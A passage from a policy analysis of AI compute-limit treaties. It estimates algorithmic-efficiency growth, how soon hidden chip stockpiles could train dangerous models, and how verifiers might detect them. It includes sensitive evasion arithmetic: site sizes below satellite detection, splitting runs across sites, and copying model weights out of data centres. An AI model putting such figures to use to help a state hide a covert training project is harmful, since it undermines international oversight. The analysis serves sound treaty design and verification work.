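A state whose largest hidden run is too small to produce a dangerous model this year may manage it later with the same chips, because training methods and data keep improving. Suppose a capability takes C FLOP to reach today, and algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor g each year. After t years the capability takes

C / g^t

Better efficiency also lets a developer reach a higher capability with the same compute, so a treaty that caps only FLOP allows more capable models every year. According to *The Closing Window*, governments could probably no longer restrain AI by controlling compute if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. How soon a few thousand hidden chips become dangerous depends heavily on g, and published estimates of g differ by more than a factor of ten.

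### Catching up and moving ahead

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) distinguishes catch-up progress from progress at the frontier. Catch-up progress is how quickly the compute needed to match a capability falls once somebody has reached it. Progress at the frontier is how much improved methods add to the capabilities of the best models, for a given growth in compute.

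Analysts can observe catch-up from release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute. To measure progress at the frontier, they would need to know what a developer in 2012 could have achieved with far more chips, which nobody tried. Instead, they usually train small models with old methods and extrapolate.

Catching up is probably faster than advancing the frontier. Followers know that the goal is reachable, may have read how the leader got there, and can train on the leader's outputs. The treaty partly determines which rate applies to a hidden project. If it stops everybody short of a dangerous capability, a hidden project has no leader to follow. Under Plan A, declared developers keep advancing, so a hidden project could follow them.

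### How researchers estimate g

The most cited estimate of algorithmic progress, a factor of about 3 a year, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They studied pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their finding that, across 231 models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of 2.7 a year.

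Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single capability scale, using their scores on 38 tests. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

In this model, k is how much capability rises with the natural logarithm of compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each trained at several sizes with the same recipe. If b rises by Δb a year, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls each year by a factor of g = e^(Δb / k). With average values of 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, g is about 6.

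Small errors in k matter a great deal because k is in the exponent. The LLaMA 2 family alone gives a g of 4, and LLaMA 3.1 gives 20. Ho and colleagues distrust the higher figure but found no strong reason to drop it, so their range runs from 1 to 50. When they tracked the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, they got 9.

MIRI estimated catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed to reach a given score fell between 2023 and 2025. For each of a series of scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks, MIRI fitted a line through the models that reached the score with less compute than any earlier model. The median rate across the scores was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Rates for individual scores ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, which is a reason to prefer the median. After allowing for other evidence, the author expected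 about 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

A critic in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that two models trained with unusually large amounts of compute, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were driving the result. Removing them lowered the average to 44× and left the median at 16×, and the critic withdrew the point. Other objections still apply, because developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks, and training FLOP does not capture much of the computing that reasoning models do, which happens when they answer questions. Even so, the critic forecast that the compute needed for one particular score would fall about 13-fold in the year to September 2026.

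Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a more recent best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. This estimate includes post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason, for which little public data exists. The newsletter acknowledges that companies often don't disclose their training compute, and that the 2024 study assumed every developer had equally good methods at any given time. One critic calculated that this assumption could have inflated the estimated growth rate as much as ninefold.

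*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources for a lower rate of 3-fold to 4-fold a year, though one is the 2024 study again and another is a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Much larger figures often describe falling prices. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the price of using a model of fixed ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, but that decline includes the effects of cheaper hardware and changes in what companies charge. Using it in the formula would make hidden compute look far more dangerous than it is.

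### How soon a hidden run becomes large enough

Suppose a capability takes 10^27 FLOP today. A hidden run using 10,000 H100e for 100 days can supply 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 29 times too little. If algorithmic progress divides the required compute by g each year, the same hidden run will be enough after ln(C / H) / ln(g) years, where C is the compute required today and H is the compute the hidden run can supply.

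| Source of the rate | g | FLOP needed after one year | Years until the hidden run is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 | 3.3 × 10^26 | 3.1 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 1.9 |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.5 |
| MIRI, median | 16 | 6.3 × 10^25 | 1.2 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 0.8 |

Epoch AI's interval of 2 to 50 alone implies a wait of ten months to almost five years. The state would then need another 100 days for the run.

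Hiding ten times as many chips lets a state reach a given capability ln(10) / ln(g) years sooner, where g is the factor by which better algorithms cut the compute needed each year. That is 2.1 years if g is 3, one year if g is 10, and less than seven months if g is 60. The faster methods improve, the less time verifiers gain by shrinking a hidden stockpile. For the same reason, inefficiency delays the state only a little. Splitting a run across ten sites raises the compute needed 1.6-fold, which adds five months if g is 3 and less than three months if g is 10.

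### Gains that depend on scale

Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggest that some improvements help large training runs more than small ones, whereas the formula treats them as equally useful to both. The experiments compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. Epoch AI reports that the modern transformer was 6.3 times more efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP, the advantage exceeds 20,000-fold. Most of it comes from two changes, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and data.

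In that comparison, a run with a thirtieth of the compute gained only about a quarter as much. The hidden run in the example is also about a thirtieth of the size of the run it is meant to match. If future improvements behaved like the transformer, the hidden project would need methods that cut a large run's compute about 120-fold to get a 30-fold saving itself. At a g of 3, it would have to wait 4.4 years for them instead of 3.1.

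The experiments were tiny, though. The hidden run would use about a billion times more compute than the larger of the two comparisons, and nobody has shown that the pattern continues that far. The 2024 study tested for changes of this kind and found their effect negligible. But it used published models, whose compute and methods improved together, and Ho and colleagues note that this makes the two effects hard to separate. Epoch AI thinks better data explains at least as much of the measured progress as scale does, partly because capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

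If much algorithmic progress depends on scale, a covert project gains less from other people's discoveries. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case in which a better algorithm adds nothing until the developer has enough training compute to use it.

### Whether a hidden project would keep up

The measured rates of algorithmic progress come from an industry with rapidly growing compute and thousands of researchers who read each other's papers. A hidden project would have to run its experiments on the same few chips it needs for training.

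Larsen reports the AI Futures Project's best guess that with ten times less compute, an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, would go six times slower (80% interval 3.5 to 8). In one branch of Plan A, the covert project has about a 200th of the compute that declared projects use for AI research. If the same relationship held at that ratio, the covert project's research would go about 60 times slower (18 to 120 using the ends of the interval). The true figure could easily be outside this range, since the original guess covers only a factor of ten. Astral Codex Ten reports the AI Futures Project's calculation that a project with 1.5% of the world's compute would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

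But a covert project can also use what others discover. Plan A makes this easy, because it requires developers to publish their research so that each government can see what the other's companies are doing. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, a company publishes a way for models to keep learning after release, which the scenario calls "a huge gift" to any covert projects. This risk is why Plan A restrains algorithms more tightly than chips.

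The gap in the example might close in three years if every improvement reached the hidden project immediately, and might stay open for decades if none did. How much would reach it is uncertain. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that methods shared across the industry made training 7.5 times more efficient over the period it studied, while methods specific to one developer created differences of up to 61-fold in the compute needed for the same capability. A hidden project that learned only what was public could therefore be far behind the best company. At a g of 3, a 61-fold disadvantage amounts to a lag of 3.7 years, though 61-fold is the largest difference in the study and most would be smaller.

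Some improvements also spread more easily than others. A paper can describe a new architecture, but it can't contain a large library of training exercises or software tuned to a particular company's hardware. Epoch AI notes that Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion. A secret project would have trouble placing orders of that kind, though it might steal the finished data instead. Larsen suggests looking for ways to reward research into methods that work only at large scale, since these would help legal projects and be of little use to covert ones.

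### Rediscovery and much more efficient designs

One reader asked Larsen what would stop a covert project from recreating the algorithms that everyone else had agreed to avoid. A treaty cannot stop a small group from rediscovering an idea, but it can make the idea hard to test. Epoch AI cites a researcher who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but fail at large scale. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* goes further, arguing that most past innovations would not have happened without cheaper compute because researchers found them by trial and error.

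China's AI companies are the closest real test. In testimony to the US House select committee on China, Chan describes how export controls pushed them towards algorithmic and engineering solutions. Anthropic, which competes with them and favours tighter controls, considers their models "not far behind" American ones despite the large American lead in compute. This shows that a shortage of chips can direct effort towards efficiency. The companies' experience is weaker evidence about a secret project, because they could publish, hire openly, rent chips abroad and learn from models that others had released.

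AI systems that do research could speed up algorithmic progress. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that the first systems that can fully automate AI development might produce dramatically better ones within months, even on a fixed number of chips. Forethought accepts that experiments need compute and that training takes time, but thinks there are plausible ways around both. For instance, more efficient algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. Epoch AI's newsletter is more doubtful, but still gives roughly a 15% chance that automated research would bring something like a 100,000-fold improvement in a year. At that rate, the hidden run in the example would be large enough in under four months.

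That argument concerns a project that already has such a system. Other critics of Plan A worry that researchers could make a discovery with little compute, perhaps by working with toy models to find a design closer to the human brain. One of the plan's authors replied that such sudden leaps have been rare, and that people have thought about brain-like designs for a long time without success. This is a fair reason to think a leap is unlikely in any given year, but it doesn't help a treaty much if one happens. A single 30-fold improvement would immediately close the gap in the example, and nobody could have predicted the date from an average value of g.

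### Stolen models and borrowed outputs

A state can skip the training run by stealing a finished model's weights (its parameters). DeepSeek-V3's weights take up about 670 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter. They would fit on a portable drive, and a 100 Mbit/s connection could transfer them in 15 hours.

According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A would give declared data centres connections so slow that copying the weights out would take decades, and guards would search people for drives. For a file the size of DeepSeek-V3's, making the copying take even one decade would mean limiting outgoing traffic to about 17 kilobits per second, which is too little to serve many customers. Larger models would permit faster links. The scenario also assumes that the governments become confident in their defences before they let declared projects grow again. Larsen lists as an open question whether anyone will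 be able to tell early on that theft is preventable.

A state that stole a model trained with 10^27 FLOP would still need chips to run it and train it further, but it would start with the equivalent of 29 of its own hidden runs in training compute.

Distillation, training a model on another model's outputs, saves less but does not require a break-in if the stronger model is commercially available. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of an earlier language model, BERT, and took 3% of the compute. The same saving on a 10^27 FLOP model would reduce the compute needed to 3 × 10^25 FLOP, just within reach of the hidden run. But a small model from years ago may not be a reliable guide to frontier systems. DistilBERT's developers also had full access to the model they copied, while a covert project would have to send its questions through ordinary accounts and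 risk the provider noticing.

Distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing capability, but does not by itself take the student beyond the teacher. It is therefore a much larger problem for a treaty that lets declared models advance than for one that halts them all. MIRI's catch-up rates already include the savings from distillation, so adding them again would count them twice. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their analysis.

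IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that US agencies help companies counter hostile distillation of their models. Larsen says the AI Futures Project still needs better ways to bound how much capability a covert project could gain from distillation.

### What limits on research would change

Governments could slow the decline in required compute by restricting what researchers publish or what they work on. Restricting publication would mainly delay the hidden project's access to new methods. With a two-year delay, the gap in the example would close after 5.1 years instead of 3.1 at a g of 3, and after 3.5 years instead of 1.5 at a g of 10. Slowing the research itself has a larger effect over a long treaty. If efficiency improved by 50% a year (a g of 1.5), the rate Rahman assumed under strict controls, the gap would take 8.3 years to close.

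Limits on training compute may slow algorithmic progress even without any rule about research. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that developers who cannot scale up will find fewer improvements and benefit less from them. If so, algorithmic progress would be slower under a treaty that limits everyone's compute than it was from 2012 to 2025. The effect would be weaker for progress that comes from better data. Larsen wants research on how much a ban on large experiments would slow algorithmic progress, because the case for regulating algorithms instead of total compute depends on the answer.

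Stopping algorithmic progress would be much harder than slowing it. According to Astral Codex Ten, some cheap measures could slow it, but stopping it might require interventions that seem authoritarian or a general economic slowdown. Inspectors looking for large data centres would be unlikely to notice a few people testing ideas on ordinary computers.

Supporters of stricter rules want penalties for sharing dangerous discoveries, as governments already impose for nuclear weapons research. Plan A favors openness, which reduces the reward for racing to a discovery and lets outsiders judge whether a declared project is safe. It also argues that secrecy probably wouldn't restrain the parties most able to cheat. If American and Chinese officials monitored each other's laboratories but kept the results from everyone else, both governments would still learn of a highly efficient algorithm, and either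 could run it in secret.

A government running a covert project would presumably exempt its own researchers from any limits it had agreed to, but the limits would still reduce what the project could take from declared developers. If the AI Futures Project is right about how much a shortage of chips slows research, a small covert project would get most of what it learned from those developers.

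## Setting treaty thresholds from the estimates

Declared developers can train up to a treaty's training limit, and better methods let them build more capable models within it every year, but a cheating state ignores the limit and trains the largest model its hidden chips allow. Before choosing a limit, negotiators need to know how large a hidden run could become before anyone stopped it, and whether a run of that size would be dangerous.

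### From an estimate to a limit

An analyst can work this out in five steps:

1. Name the violation that matters, as the amount of training compute, D, that would produce a dangerous model with today's methods.
2. Take a cautious, high estimate of the hidden chips that could work on a single run.
3. Convert those chips into a training run of H FLOP, over the time the state would probably have before verifiers caught it.
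4. Multiply H by g^t to allow for algorithmic progress over the t years until the treaty's next review. As before, g is the factor by which better methods cut the compute needed each year.
5. Multiply the proposed limit, L, by g^t as well, and compare both results with D.

The treaty gives enough protection until the review if

H × g^t < D and L × g^t < D

Negotiators can always meet the condition on L by choosing a lower limit. But a lower limit doesn't change H, which shrinks only if the state has fewer hidden chips or less time to use them.

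The first step is the least certain, because nobody knows D. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, gives this as a reason for setting its limits low. A median estimate of hidden chips would be too low for the second step, because there would be an even chance that the state had hidden more.

The third step depends on whether verifiers detect the project before the run ends. At the 14% yearly exposure rate from the four historical programmes, they would need more than four years for an even chance of finding it. Rahman estimates that the longest sensible run under a strict treaty is 740 days, or about two years, so a cautious analyst would assume the state finishes its run.

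Suppose D is 10^27 FLOP and the state can conceal 10,000 H100e at one site. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, H reaches 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP after 740 days, about a quarter of D. The table shows how long that margin lasts if the hidden run uses the best methods available at the time of the review.

| g | Hidden run in today's terms, review after 1 year | Review after 3 years | Years until the margin is gone |
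|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 8.5 × 10^26 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 7.6 × 10^26 | 6.8 × 10^27 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 2.5 × 10^29 | 0.6 |

The last column, ln(D / H) / ln(g), gives the latest sensible date for a review. Under MIRI's draft, a review conference would meet every three years, which would be soon enough only at the slowest rate in the table. If the state could conceal 100,000 H100e, the hidden run would reach 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP with today's methods, and no schedule of reviews would help.

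Declared training needs the same check. If g is 10, a legal run of 10^24 FLOP three years from now would produce as good a model as a run of 10^27 FLOP today, so the limit would permit a model it was meant to prevent.

An average value of g also hides sudden jumps. MIRI cites an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years' progress at the usual rate. A discovery of that size would immediately use up the fourfold margin in the example, so negotiators might want a margin large enough to cover at least one such discovery.

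### What four proposals would forbid

Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits in four proposals from 2025: MIRI's draft treaty, *Building the Pause Button* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre. The table converts limits on a cluster's speed into H100s, at about 10^15 FLOP/s each. If the proposals meant 8-bit operations, each limit would equal half as many chips.

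| Proposal | Forbidden run (FLOP) | Licensed or monitored run (FLOP) | Forbidden cluster | Licensed or monitored cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 10^24 | 10^22 | No limit given | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | No limit given | No limit given | No limit given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^19 FLOP/s (10,000 H100s) | 10^17 FLOP/s (100 H100s) |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^20 FLOP/s (100,000 H100s) | 10^18 FLOP/s (1,000 H100s) |

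MIRI's draft treaty also forbids more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on any model that existed before the treaty. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. MIRI set its main limit slightly below the compute used for DeepSeek-V3, so it would forbid training runs as large as some that companies have already done. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent, since it made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

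Capping a cluster's speed also limits how quickly a developer can exceed the cap on total compute. At 40% utilisation, the largest cluster that Miotti and colleagues permit would take almost eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP. Aguirre's largest permitted cluster is ten times faster and would take about 290 days, so inspectors would have only that long to notice. Both times would be shorter if a developer could train one model across several permitted clusters.

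The next table gives the number of hidden chips that would break each limit at a single site.

| Limit (FLOP) | H100e needed in 100 days | H100e needed in 740 days | Power of the 100-day site, if it used H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 290 | 40 | 0.5 MW |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 400 | 5 MW |
| 10^27 | 290,000 | 40,000 | 500 MW |

A limit of 10^27 is much easier to verify. Breaking it in 100 days would take about three times as many chips as Koopmanschap and Barten think a state might hide at one site, though a state willing to take longer could do it with 40,000. But the limit would also let declared developers train models with two and a half times the compute of Grok 3.

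The proposals also differ in how they would search for hidden sites. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's classification, Al Ramiah and colleagues and Aguirre include no search methods. Miotti and colleagues include satellites, aircraft and power monitoring, while MIRI adds whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence and checks on where researchers work. Al Ramiah and colleagues' limit of 10^25 is hard to judge because a 5-megawatt site could exceed it and their proposal does not make anyone responsible for finding such a site.

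### Why a limit of 10^24 FLOP depends on tracking chips

MIRI's draft lets owners keep up to 16 H100s without monitoring. These would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP with 16-bit training at 40% utilisation. MIRI estimates two years because it assumes 8-bit training at 50% utilisation. Either is long enough to deter most people from trying. The rule also inconveniences few people, since 16 H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025.

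By contrast, a state with a hidden stockpile of 100,000 H100e at one site could perform about 340 times the 10^24 FLOP limit in 100 days, and would pass the limit in the first seven hours. Even 290 H100e could break it in 100 days. They would draw about half a megawatt, while the evidence that satellites can find data centres covers only sites above 10 megawatts. Verifiers therefore cannot enforce this limit by looking for buildings, and have to keep chips from reaching undeclared ones.

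MIRI rates how useful each method would be for helping foreign verifiers find clusters of different sizes. It considers supply-chain records and whistleblowers very useful at every size down to 16 H100s, but satellites very useful only at 10,000 H100e or more. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, though the one for satellites is consistent with Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis.

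The draft's other main tool is consolidation, which means moving chips into a limited number of declared buildings. Large data centres could stay where they are but would be monitored. Owners of smaller clusters would have to move their chips into shared facilities, but could keep using them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Afterwards, any cluster of more than 16 H100e outside a declared building would be a violation, so inspectors who found one would not have to prove what it had been computing.

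Even very good tracking would not prevent every breach of a 10^24 FLOP limit. At the low end of the Plan A interval, a state could keep 0.1% of the world's computing power out of the inventory, which would have been about 48,000 H100e in November 2026. At one site, these chips could pass 10^24 FLOP in 15 hours but would need about 20 months to reach 10^27. The low limit is best understood as a buffer, because verifiers may be able to stop a violator before its run grows to a thousand times the limit.

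### How much doubt a treaty can tolerate

Nuclear negotiators faced a similar choice about how much undetected cheating to accept. Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) reports that in 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three test-ban inspections a year, while the United States asked for seven.

The earlier example of a search for data centres shows why calculation alone could not have settled the matter. The search flagged 34 buildings, nine of which held hidden chips. Inspectors who chose buildings at random would have a 62% chance of finding at least one hidden site in three visits, and a 91% chance in seven. If there were only one hidden site among the same 25 false alarms, the chances would be 12% and 27%. The value of four more inspections therefore depends on the number of hidden sites, which the inspectors do not yet know.

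MIRI's draft treaty allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, which would raise the chance of finding the single site to 77%. However, an Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus. Its first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. MIRI modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council votes to stop it. An AI treaty would probably need a similar rule.

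In 1988, the American arms-control adviser Paul Nitze told the Senate that verification of a missile treaty would be "effective" if the United States could detect any militarily significant Soviet violation in time to respond and deny the Soviets any benefit. This standard is more useful than certainty because it allows verifiers to miss small violations as long as they catch militarily significant ones early enough.

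A secret run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP would break MIRI's limit. But with the methods of late 2024, it would produce a model roughly as capable as DeepSeek-V3, which anyone can download, so missing it would do little harm. A run of 10^27 FLOP might be significant. In the procedure above, verification therefore has to keep secret runs below D, and L can be set well below D.

Whether verifiers could respond in time depends on the size of the stockpile. MIRI's draft gives a suspected state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint, five days to explain itself, and 24 hours to admit inspectors once the Council approves a visit. This takes about a week, plus however long the Council needs to decide. A project with 48,000 H100e would need 20 months to reach 10^27 FLOP, which leaves plenty of time if suspicion arises early. A project with 1.5 million H100e at 15 sites would need about a month, even with the losses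 from splitting the run. Daley points out that verifiers get no warning if they discover a run only after the state has trained and copied the model.

A treaty would have to spell out the standard in more detail. Daley lists some of the questions:

- How large an undeclared run must verifiers be able to detect?
- With what probability, and how quickly?
- How should they add up a run that a state has spread over several sites?
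- When has training become so efficient that the agreed limit is obsolete?

Technical evidence narrows the range of reasonable thresholds, but politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. Some will use real uncertainty to block an agreement. Opponents of a nuclear test ban correctly pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. But estimates of how easily a country could do this in secret depended on doubtful assumptions about geology and construction, and opponents chose the ones that made cheating look easiest. Opponents of a compute limit could similarly rely on the high ends of the intervals for hidden chips.

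Daley also warns that better monitoring can make agreement harder. To check that a run stayed below a limit, inspectors may ask about a country's chips, how it connects them and what they are running. The answers could also reveal how fast the country can mobilise its computing power and which buildings are used for military work. A government that fears this will release less data. Its rivals will then be less sure that it is complying and will ask for more access.

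Low thresholds make this problem worse because they cover many more buildings, some of which would belong to armed forces and intelligence agencies. MIRI would let inspectors use less intrusive methods at sensitive sites but acknowledges that other countries might consider this unfair.

Joint testing could settle some of the technical questions before negotiators take positions. The Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks AI needs much shorter cycles, in which laboratories, chip makers and government agencies test what each method can detect, how quickly, and what secrets it reveals. Little testing of this kind has been published. For example, the sample for Clymer's satellite classifier included only four sites below 10 megawatts.

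### Staying ahead of a hidden project, or stopping everyone

Which violations matter most depends on the treaty. Under Plan A, declared projects keep far more compute than any hidden one, so a hidden project is dangerous mainly if it can catch up with them. MIRI's draft treaty stops large training runs everywhere, so a hidden project is dangerous if it can reach a certain capability.

Suppose negotiators follow Plan A's approach and want a hidden project to need at least ten years for research that declared developers could do in one. Larsen estimates a sixfold slowdown with a tenth of the compute. If the same relationship holds at other ratios, the hidden project can have at most about a nineteenth of the compute that declared developers use for research. In the scenario, they use 100 million H100e, so the limit is 5.2 million. The ends of Larsen's interval for the slowdown give limits of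 1.4 million and 7.8 million.

The estimated median of 1.5 million hidden H100e is below the central figure but slightly above the lowest one. This calculation assumes that the hidden project learns nothing from declared developers, even though Plan A requires them to publish. It therefore doesn't show what the plan could tolerate unless compute matters much more than access to other developers' methods.

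MIRI argues that the danger depends on how many chips escape monitoring, and not only on their share of the world's total, so a growing supply of registered chips would not make the missing ones unimportant. If 100,000 H100e are enough to train a dangerous model, they are still enough when everyone else has 200 million.

The same hidden project would have far less compute than declared developers under Plan A, but under MIRI's limit it would be far ahead of everyone else still training models. In one branch of Plan A, the covert project has 500,000 H100e, only about a 200th of the compute that declared developers use for research. Under MIRI's limit, that much compute could do a training run more than a thousand times larger than any legal one, even if it were split among five sites.

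Tom Davidson's "dry tinder" objection is that companies could use their declared chips to race if the treaty collapsed. Those same chips also keep a hidden project behind. With a world stock of 200 million H100e, 1% of the chips could perform 10^27 FLOP in about two weeks. Larsen's alternative, which mainly limits compute, would leave fewer chips available for a race, but it would also make a hidden stockpile larger relative to the declared stock. If the treaty cut the declared stock to 2 million H100e and a hidden 500,000 survived, the hidden project would have a quarter as much compute as everyone else combined.

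The objection also applies to MIRI's draft, because it lets owners keep their chips and use them to run existing models. MIRI accepts that a country that openly broke the treaty might need little time to build a dangerous system. If governments had destroyed the existing chips and dismantled the supply chain, the country might need a decade or more. MIRI decided that the extra time was not clearly worth losing the benefits of today's AI. Its draft instead allows limits on chip production, and a country that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its clusters. MIRI also mentions switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters, but leaves them out of the draft.

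The case for a strict halt starts from uncertainty about D. If nobody can tell in advance which run will produce a dangerous model, a treaty that lets declared developers continue may end in disaster even if no state cheats. MIRI expects that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone, so it takes little comfort in the prospect that a declared project would build it first. A halt also leaves a hidden project with no more advanced project to copy, and MIRI would ban research that might make training more efficient.

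Critics reply that a halt gives a determined cheat more to gain and leaves nobody ahead of the cheat. MIRI partly agrees, writing that world leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of a covert project succeeding against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. It mainly proposes better verification and the threat of force, including attacks on data centres as a last resort. The threat works only if somebody finds the data centre, so a strict halt depends more on estimates of hidden compute than Plan A does.

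The gap between the two positions depends on D. If a dangerous model needs 10^29 FLOP, a hidden project with 500,000 H100e would need years to train one under either treaty, and Plan A's main risk comes from declared developers. If it needs 10^26 FLOP, the hidden project could train one within ten days, and more compute elsewhere would help only if declared developers had already built something that could defend against that model.

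### Lowering the hidden total

Governments can also limit the amount of hidden compute, both before and after a treaty begins. An early inventory helps most while chip sales are growing quickly, and it can begin before the treaty is signed. MIRI recommends that intelligence agencies start mapping data centres and smuggling routes now, and that the United States and China exchange confidential lists of sites early in negotiations.

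MIRI's draft treaty gives each country 120 days after entry into force to find, register and consolidate every cluster of more than 16 H100e. An appendix sets a different schedule, which starts with the clusters that could break the limit soonest. MIRI's times to reach 10^24 FLOP assume 8-bit training at 50% utilisation.

| Size of cluster (H100e) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Deadline for registration |
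|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 days | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Except for the largest clusters, each deadline falls about when the cluster could first break the limit. The last row conflicts with the 120 days in the main text, and negotiators would have to choose between them. A staged schedule lets inspectors spend the first weeks on the clusters that matter most, but MIRI notes that it also gives a state more opportunity to hide chips.

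The register would list the location, type and serial numbers of the chips, and countries would update it every 90 days. They would announce transfers 14 days in advance so that inspectors could watch. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, so that unwitnessed scrapping would not leave a gap in the chip balance.

Paying chip owners could make the register more complete. MIRI suggests that governments buy chips, offer cheap electricity at monitored sites, and buy broken chips at a lower price so that nobody repairs them for secret use. These offers would appeal to companies and individuals, including owners of smuggled chips if the treaty let them register without penalty, but would do little to deter a government that had decided to cheat.

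Informants are more useful against such a government. MIRI's draft offers them and their families asylum and cancels any contract that would stop them from reporting. It does not offer money, because governments might see this as paying citizens to betray their country. Wasil and colleagues do recommend rewards. A treaty could test the objection by first offering rewards only for reports about private companies. If rewards raised the yearly exposure rate from 14% to 20%, a project's chance of staying secret for three years would fall from 64% to 51%.

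Inspections reduce the hidden total when they find a site. They also discourage a state from building large sites, which limits the size of the training run it can attempt. A state that moves from one site of 100,000 H100e to ten sites of 10,000 loses about a third of its effective compute and needs more people.

Scheduled reviews can keep a growing danger from going unnoticed under an outdated limit, although they do not reduce the number of hidden chips. Between review conferences, the treaty's technical body would test models that developers trained legally with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. If these models became more capable without using more compute, the body could estimate g from the improvement. It could also immediately tighten a threshold for 30 days, but the United States and China would both have to agree to keep the change after that.

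There is a limit to how far reviews can lower the thresholds. MIRI calculates that if algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling each year, the size of cluster that needs monitoring will have to fall by two-thirds each year, from 16 H100s to about five after one year and two after two years. By the first scheduled review, it would be less than a single H100, and inspectors would have to monitor ordinary consumer computers. MIRI doubts that this is possible and thinks it would be wrong to try, which is one of its main reasons for wanting to restrict research as well as chips.
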